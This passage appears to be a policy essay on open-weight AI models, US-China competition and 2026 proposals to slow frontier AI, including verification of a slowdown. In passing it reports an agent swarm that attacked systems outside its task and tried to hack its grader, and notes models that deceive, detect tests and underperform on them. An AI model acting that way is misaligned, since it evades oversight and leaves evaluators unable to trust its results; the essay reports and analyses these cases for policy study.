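Officials who want the United States to stay ahead can object that a published American model saves China the money, time and scarce chips it would have needed to train one. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to guard their weights against Chinese spies, which would be pointless if the laboratories published them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a version of Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. The model was old, so China probably gained little from it, but it would gain much more from a frontier model.

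However, rivals can also learn from closed models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of those companies' strategy.

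A rival gains less from distilling a model than from having its weights, and developers can obstruct distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. If such measures work and Chinese progress depends on copying, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen.

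Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay on the grounds that China would steal closed ones anyway, so keeping them closed would mostly deprive America's allies, universities and small companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a related argument in a July 2026 letter signed by about two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it would profit if those models stayed unrestricted.

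The stronger argument for openness within the relative-advantage framing is that it helps a country set standards. If programmers around the world build on one country's models, that country has more say over the tools, technical conventions and political content that everyone else inherits. A free model also takes customers from closed competitors, which need the revenue to train their next models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now face this pressure from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

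China's government seems to accept this reasoning. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about creating lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committee's chairman and his counterpart on the select committee compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

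The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A chip seller can stop shipping chips, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't stop a company from using a copy it has already downloaded. The publisher can still withhold later versions, which gives it considerable leverage while models improve every few months, and Beijing may be preparing to use that leverage. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Under such limits, an American company that had built its products on those models would either keep its old copies and slowly fall behind or spend months replacing them.

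### How openness could affect the risk of catastrophe

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, set out much of the theory in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), before open-weight language models existed. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, and thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably do good in the long term too. His main concern was that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities would leave competitors more closely matched just as advanced AI arrived. A competitor might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that took time or made its system perform worse.

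In the race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader's publications let the second team close half the gap, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent, even though enmity is unchanged and no team has become less capable.

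Bostrom also thought that whether openness is good in the long term might depend on whose welfare counts. Openness may bring advanced AI sooner, and people alive today have some reason to accept extra risk for that, because many of them will die of diseases that AI might help cure. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, a ten-year delay matters little compared with a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing. So two people who agree on every probability and don't care which country wins can still disagree about openness.

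Open weights also limit what governments could do after a warning. Governments could order a few companies to stop training new models, but they couldn't collect the copies already downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that nobody can contain an advanced model after its release, though it also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. A halt would still have some effect, because training a much more capable model takes a great many chips. It would help least if the models already in circulation were dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, perhaps after someone had adapted them or combined them with better tools.

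Outsiders can study an open model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests, and see how the model behaves without its filters, which closed laboratories seldom allow. DeepSeek gives outside inspection as one of its reasons for publishing weights. With a closed model, the developer decides who may test it and for how long. But if outsiders find a serious flaw in an open model, the developer can fix it only in the next version. Anyone who has the old version can keep using it, including people who want it because of the flaw.

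Safety researchers have disagreed about openness for at least a decade, partly because some fear concentrated power. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people are "justifiably afraid" of leaving a small group to create general AI and choose its values. Katzke and Futerman have the same worry about the winner of an AI race. Open weights offer some protection, since a government can't cut its critics off from a model that runs on their own machines. They offer less if power comes from running millions of copies at once, because only the owners of large data centres can do that.

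### Resilience instead of limited access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trying to limit who has access to dangerous AI. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than laboratories invent them. They think limiting access concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If everyone's safety depends on a few companies keeping a secret, one theft can undo it. They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to withstand attacks and accidents whoever has the technology. Within organisations, they recommend monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a misbehaving system, and giving each program no more access than it needs.

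Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), puts the gap between frontier and public capabilities at a few months at most. They argue that if limiting access can gain only that much time, governments should urgently invest in resilience.

A delay is still worth something if defenders use it. Suppose defenders get early access to a new hacking model and each month repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws that it can exploit. When attackers get an equally good model, this share of the flaws is still open:

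| Flaws repaired each month | After a 5-month delay | After a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

These repair rates are invented. Starting from a repair rate of 10 percent a month and a five-month delay, doubling the rate helps about as much as doubling the delay (33 percent left unrepaired versus 35 percent). If foreign developers will publish an equally good model in five months anyway, governments can influence only the repair rate. The early access for trusted partners in the June 2026 order on cybersecurity follows a similar idea.

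Resilience is a less convincing answer to other dangers. A software company can patch a million computers overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Screening DNA orders would help without limiting access to AI, but a determined attacker might need only one careless supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people will stay in control of the technology. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control within a few years will doubt that circuit breakers designed for ordinary software can stop them, and will want fewer people to have the weights.

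### American policy before and after R1

Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), considered restricting open weights, monitoring them or simply promoting them, and chose monitoring. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do without them. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict existing models, but to collect evidence about particular risks and be ready to act. The advice was reasonable for the models of July 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

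In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public models. Anyone could download it and use it commercially. Days later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

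American hawks had mainly worried that China would build on American open models, but after R1 they worried that everyone, including American companies, would build on Chinese ones. They still wanted to stay ahead of China, but this aim now led them to a different policy. When American companies published the best open models, restricting them would have denied something to China. Once a Chinese company was publishing models of similar quality, restrictions would mostly have removed that company's American competitors.

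*America's AI Action Plan* adopted the newer argument in July 2025. It says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models.

In August 2026 the White House completed guidelines for the voluntary testing that Trump had ordered in June. The guidelines cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempt American open-weight models, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that open models could face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

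From the standpoint of absolute harm, the exemption is backwards, because the government asks to test models that their developers can switch off but not models that nobody can recall. The exemption may matter little now, since the House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no open model that can compete with China's on price and performance. But *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) reports that the Act, which passed the House subcommittee on 1 September, would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models. If the policy succeeds, American companies will publish much more capable models without any government test.

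The two framings need not conflict over every American release. If an American open model is no more capable than the best Chinese one, publishing it gives rivals and criminals little they could not already download, and may win back some users. The decision is harder when a model would be more capable than any open model already available.

The support for open models may also be weaker than it sounds. In August the White House named 15 technologies critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

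The US government has been cautious about restricting Chinese models. An interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek on the main trade blacklist, but the administration held off (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). Private companies can still use DeepSeek's technology, but in October the Department of Homeland Security banned it from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

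Blacklisting a Chinese developer would do little to stop Americans from using its weights, because it limits what the developer can buy. Zhipu is already on the list and still publishes models that Americans download. A ban on private use would also be hard to enforce, since a company can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

### Chinese policy in 2026

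China's position is less settled than its record of releases suggests. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as permission to publish everything. Webster points out that Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable, and that Chinese law gives equal weight to development and security. He concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts thought the government might soon change the rules because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were nearing the frontier.

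Either framing could lead China to stop releasing the weights of its best models. Officials might want to deny foreigners an advantage, or they might worry that a model that can be used to break into American banks can also be used to break into Chinese ones. Concern about American models like Mythos has already strengthened Beijing's interest in protecting its own.

DeepSeek published its own rules on 3 December 2026. It still prefers to publish weights, but a model approved for its hosted service now needs separate approval before anyone can download it. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and leading closed models, ChinaTechNews reports.

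Comparisons like these show what a new release adds, but developers could misuse them. If every developer may publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available, ten successive releases raise the danger by 63 percent, even though each looked harmless. Comparing an open model with a closed one is also weak because the closed model's developer can watch for abuse and cut off users. A sounder rule would also set a fixed limit on a published model's capabilities, regardless of what competitors have released.

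### Who uses open models, and who misuses them

Open-weight models have a large share of at least one market. Vercel, an American company, runs a service that passes software developers' requests to many AI models. Open-weight models handled 54 percent of its traffic on 25 August 2026, after a record 62 percent three days earlier, and Global Times credits several Chinese models with most of the surge. The figures count tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so they overstate open models' share of spending. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 54 percent of the tokens would account for only about 11 percent of spending. The figures also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

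*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that congressional investigators found Chinese open models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies used them for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. Supporters of openness want this kind of ordinary commercial adoption, and it suggests that the argument about standards has some basis in practice.

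The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones overall, but the gap may be narrower in hacking. An American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Zhipu and might benefit from alarm about it, but NIST, the US government's standards institute, also found Zhipu's model to be the best open model yet at cyber tasks.

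The size of the gap matters more when risk is framed as relative advantage than when it is framed as absolute harm. A five-month lead may greatly help an army or a company, but a bank under attack gains nothing from a better model elsewhere unless its defenders have used that model to prepare.

Criminals already use open models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a DeepSeek model to run a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security. Such tools can also use a model hosted online, so this alone does not show that the attack depended on open weights.

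The breaches were far less severe than the catastrophes that absolute-harm writers fear. They suggest that criminals will use open models when it is profitable, and that a model's safeguards may not stop them. They don't show whether an open model could help a small group make a pathogen, or how an open model would behave if it were capable enough to resist human control.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. Models with the hacking ability of Zhipu's have been public for a few months, so there has been little time for the worst uses to appear. The risk of a rare disaster is also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose open models raised the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The risk would be ten times higher, but 99 years in 100 would still pass without an epidemic, so officials could learn almost nothing about which figure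 was right from a single year without one.

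## The 2026 slowdown proposal and the US-China talks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. In January he had written that a substantial slowdown was impossible because autocracies would keep going. He still worries about autocracies in the new essay, but proposes a slowdown that he thinks would keep the United States ahead of them (Amodei, 2026). Within two weeks his main American competitors had endorsed the idea, Beijing had condemned it, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI risks.

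Both framings were prominent in Washington that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had posted widely read warnings that AI development was accelerating dangerously. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*).

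### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. He writes that it has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody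 gave them, but weaker evidence for his timetable, which depends on how fast the agents' abilities grow.

Both reasons belong to the absolute-harm framing, since a swarm that took over the internet would do so whichever country's company had built it.

The essay also answers an old objection to slowing down, that researchers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the objection was right in 2023, when studying the dangers of advanced AI in existing models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment.

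He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
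3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, sorts such measures into progress on safety, better evaluation of risk and restraint on capabilities. Embedded evaluators mainly improve the evaluation of risk. Only the second and third of Amodei's steps would restrain capabilities, and a company cannot take either alone.

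### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei tries to satisfy people who fear China by limiting how far democracies would slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

If the Chinese companies carry on as before, the American companies can't gain more time than their initial lead without falling behind, however they spread out the slowdown. Suppose they lead by six months and drop to half their normal speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. In that year they make six months' worth of progress instead of twelve, so they gain six months. At three quarters of their normal speed, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain only six months.

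Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the American frontier. The United States could make up the difference by slowing China's progress or by persuading China to slow down as well, and Amodei wants it to try both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asks Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. In the earlier illustration of chip controls, cutting the yearly growth of China's computing power from 4.5 times to 2 times delayed China by about 16 months. That delay would extend a six-month American lead to about 22 months.

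Chip controls are therefore essential to the plan unless China cooperates. Anthropic took a similar view of the advantage in a 2026 policy paper, writing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and largely need to avoid squandering it.

But holding China back may make it harder to persuade it to slow down. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complains that Amodei accepts the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. A supporter of the plan could reply that China may have more reason to accept a deal if it has little chance of winning, but a bigger lead also gives the United States less reason to offer one.

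Amodei uses both framings to explain why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he makes the safer-leader argument, saying that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He adds that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, which is a danger of relative position.

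The claim about careful American companies is in tension with the essay's own evidence. The swarm came from an American company, and Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies might still be more careful than Chinese ones, but the safer-leader argument requires a large difference in risk, which the American accidents make harder to assume.

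### What Anthropic has promised

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Gan's model of three laboratories suggests that the case for such a pause is weak if competitors carry on, but an outsider could also conclude that the company removed a rule shortly before it might have become burdensome. In September Anthropic promised only the first of Amodei's three steps, access for embedded evaluators, and did not restore the commitments. It has since begun working with such evaluators.

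The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. This is a statement of intention, and Anthropic itself would judge when the condition had been met.

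Amodei wants any federal law on frontier AI to contain at least five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

The first three would mostly show governments and the public what the companies are doing. They could pass without agreement on how fast AI should advance, and the September White House accord already encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. The last two would limit how fast the companies move, which the Trump administration has refused to do.

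In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. He again supports chip restrictions, now in three bills before Congress: MATCH and OVERWATCH, which he had already endorsed, and a bill on chip security. Mowshowitz agrees with him on all these points, though he thinks Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate.

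Anthropic tries to stay near the front of AI development so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages them to copy its speed too. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence others' safety practices, though less. If so, Anthropic could slow down alone without giving up all its influence, which weakens one of its reasons for waiting until others agree.

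### Responses to the proposal

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier and would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. One would expect this agreement in a coordination game, but it is not yet evidence that any of them will slow down. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but it released the model in early September.

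Some people who share Amodei's fear of catastrophe thought he had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted a stronger halt.

The main American opposition came from people who put more weight on the race. Trump had already declared that whoever wins AI wins. Three days after the essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that the proposal would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

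China's government objected on similar grounds. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Leicht and Singer attribute the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment, and think Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

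Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) set out the commercial case against Amodei. His essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $180 billion with three suppliers of computing power, and to pay Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the newspaper that stricter testing rules would slow smaller companies more than the leading ones.

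Global Times is a state newspaper with its own reasons to discredit the plan, but these facts matter. Buying chips is compatible with pacing, because a company can use them to serve customers or study safety. But the contracts make a slowdown more expensive, since Anthropic has to pay for the computers whether or not it has a new model to sell. The effect on competitors also depends on the rules. A speed limit on only the most capable models would restrict Anthropic first and let a company two years behind catch up. Expensive audits for every developer would instead hold back the trailing company more than Anthropic.

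Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. His objection applies most to Amodei's second step, under which companies would help set their own limits. It applies less to the law Amodei proposed in November, though a company that drafts a law's principles still has considerable influence over it.

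Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or soldiers trained to use AI. A lead would be dangerous if it let one country do something its rival could not prevent, such as disabling the rival's weapons. Ranking higher on a list of models does not show that a country can do this. If the important gaps are in manufacturing and military procurement, American companies could slow frontier development by more than Amodei's limit allows.

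Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This charge does not apply to the passage about a Chinese lead, which considers both possibilities. Bauschard repeats the familiar objection that a large American lead might provoke China to attack first. This objection is harder to answer. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) goes further and says Amodei is agitating for an AI cold war.

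### The September summit

The US and Chinese governments were discussing AI around the time Amodei's essay appeared. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators talked about AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September.

At the end of the visit they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese version, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gives, uses "AI" throughout and puts the exchange in November. Trump had made "super intelligence" the federal term for all AI, so the difference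 in names is unimportant. It matters more that neither announcement, as quoted, defines an incident.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the summit produced few breakthroughs. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. The agreement to open a communication channel did not require them to settle this disagreement, since a government that fears only its rival still wants to avoid an accidental war, and one that fears runaway AI wants an early warning.

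If a swarm like the one Amodei describes escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese banks, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a US government operation and retaliate. The White House could use the channel to tell them that nobody had ordered the attack and to help them stop it. But a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to send that message. Beijing would have more reason to believe the denial if the White House could hand over the agents' logs or a report by independent evaluators. The channel would therefore work better if companies also adopted the first of Amodei's steps.

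Amodei applauded the agreement in a footnote to Part 2, although it included neither of the limits on speed he wanted and did not change either government's chip policies.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi wanted countries to cooperate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks and keep the technology under human control.

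Xi's position can be reconciled with Beijing's attack on Amodei's plan two months earlier because the two proposals would affect China very differently. Cooperation on safety need not slow China's progress, and it gives China an equal part in writing the rules. A slowdown combined with chip controls could keep China in second place. Trump's refusal also makes sense for a leader who thinks his country is ahead, because common rules would restrict the country moving fastest.

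The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The principle suits both framings, since neither country gains if a machine starts a war by mistake. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or has three seconds to press a button. A government could also keep people involved in peacetime and remove them with a software change when war began, and its rival might not find out until the fighting started.

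BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is too vague to show that either government accepted a new restriction, and the report fits poorly with Trump's rejection of global rules. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November and, if they did, what it produced.

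*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved issues. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued its rule against renting restricted computing power to Chinese companies, which does much of what Amodei had asked for on data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the two countries' truce.

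### What binds anyone

Most of the promises from these months have no legal force:

| Measure | Who adopted it | Does law require it? | Who can tell whether they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised it | No | The evaluators |
| Slower capability gains | Several companies support the idea | No | Nobody, until companies define a limit |
| White House accord on audits and oversight | Six companies | No | Auditors and company boards |
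| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | No | Each government sees whether the other responds |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | No | Neither government can easily check the other |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | The United States | Yes | The Commerce Department, in part |

Only one measure in the table has legal force, and it protects a lead rather than addressing a catastrophe. The measures that do address a catastrophe are voluntary, even though the executives of several competing companies say they want to slow down. Nothing that Trump, Xi or Amodei did that autumn requires any company to develop its models more slowly.

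Leicht and Singer explain that the companies would first need to agree on what they were limiting, find a way to check one another and win the government's support. Not every frontier developer supports pacing, and Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk as before if even one major developer refused. Leicht also notes that the president might be able to use antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, against companies that coordinated.

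### How each side could check the other

Fudenberg and Koh's models show that a slowdown can last only if each participant can quickly tell whether the others are complying. Singer writes that the science of verification is "nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Leicht mentions several things a limit could apply to, some easier for inspectors to check than others. A limit on capabilities comes closest to addressing the danger, but a company might hide its best internal model, and some models can detect tests and might perform below their ability on them. A limit on the share of computing power used to develop new models is easier to measure. However, a chip training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions from outside the company, though someone inside with access to its logs could tell them apart.

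Embedded evaluators would have that access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks. The evaluators could hear from staff about a secret project, read internal messages and watch training as it happened. But evaluators invited in by a company would lack a bank supervisor's government authority. They could only report what they saw, and the company could end the arrangement. A law could fix this, which is one reason to prefer Amodei's November proposal to a voluntary promise.

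Using evaluators between countries would be much harder. Washington would not want Chinese inspectors reading Anthropic's messages, and Beijing would not want METR's staff inside DeepSeek. An inspector who sees more can check more thoroughly, but could also take home more secrets. Each government could appoint its own evaluators and share their conclusions, but each would then have to trust the other's appointees. A group of evaluators from several countries might be more credible, but its members could still leak secrets.

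Governments can also watch from outside, through chip sales, satellite images and electricity use, but these methods are better at locating computers than at showing how people use them. A treaty would probably need outside monitoring to make sure that no large site was missing from the list, and some kind of inspection at the sites on it.

The number of companies to monitor also matters. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier. Several Chinese developers now publish strong models, so an agreement would have to cover more Chinese companies than it would have in 2025.

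Inspectors also have to find a violation before it succeeds. Suppose monitoring has a fixed chance each month of exposing a secret project. The table gives the chance that nobody notices until the project has reached its goal:

| Chance of detection each month | Project needs 3 months | Project needs 6 months | Project needs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
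| 40% | 22% | 5% | Under 1% |

People disagree about whether verification is good enough because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Suppose monitoring had a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project each month. It would stop most attempts that took a year but only about half of those that took three months. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to produce a decisive advantage within a few months will reasonably demand far better monitoring than someone who expects slow progress. An agreement would therefore be easier to police if governments made it before either side could automate AI research, because a country that broke it would need more time to gain a decisive advantage.

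Finding a violation is useful only if the other side can respond, which it could do by resuming its own development, cutting off chips or threatening sabotage. But the United States cannot cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. To use chips to enforce a slowdown, it might have to sell China more of them in return for compliance, which Amodei opposes.

Some people support a stricter treaty that would forbid superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They concede that it would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead, risking leaks through inspections and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian governments, but they think racing is more dangerous. Someone who cares mainly about relative advantage could accept the same treaty only if they believed the American lead would not last anyway or would not be worth much.

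### Better algorithms and smaller data centres

Limits on computing power become weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips. On the estimate used earlier for chip controls, better algorithms make computing power about three times as effective each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when an agreement begins:

| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Chips needed if they improve 1.5 times a year |
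|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 13,000 |

At the faster rate, the number of chips a developer needs to train the model would fall to 1,700 in less than four years. The Framework for AI Diffusion would have let a small foreign buyer order about that many without a licence. Satellites could not distinguish a site that small from ordinary data centres. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect more and more companies and would eventually interfere with universities and hospitals.

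At the slower rate, reaching 1,700 chips would take about ten years. An agreement that also slowed research on algorithms would therefore last much longer, but that research is harder to inspect than a data centre because a new method may fit in a short file or in one researcher's memory. Forbidding scientists to work on algorithms would also be a severe restriction.

Recursive self-improvement partly eases this problem for inspectors. Limiting chips doesn't stop human researchers from thinking of better algorithms, but thousands of AI agents doing the same research would need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A limit on the computing power used for AI research would then slow both kinds of progress. It would help less if an actor outside the agreement could run capable open-weight agents on a modest number of chips.

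The objection is strongest against a permanent ban that relies on counting chips. Amodei wants a slowdown of only a year or two, and in the table a developer would still need 11,000 chips after two years, even at the faster rate. Governments may notice that many chips if they already know where most advanced chips are, but the estimate that about a million smuggled chips have reached China suggests that they don't.

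## What nuclear history does and does not show

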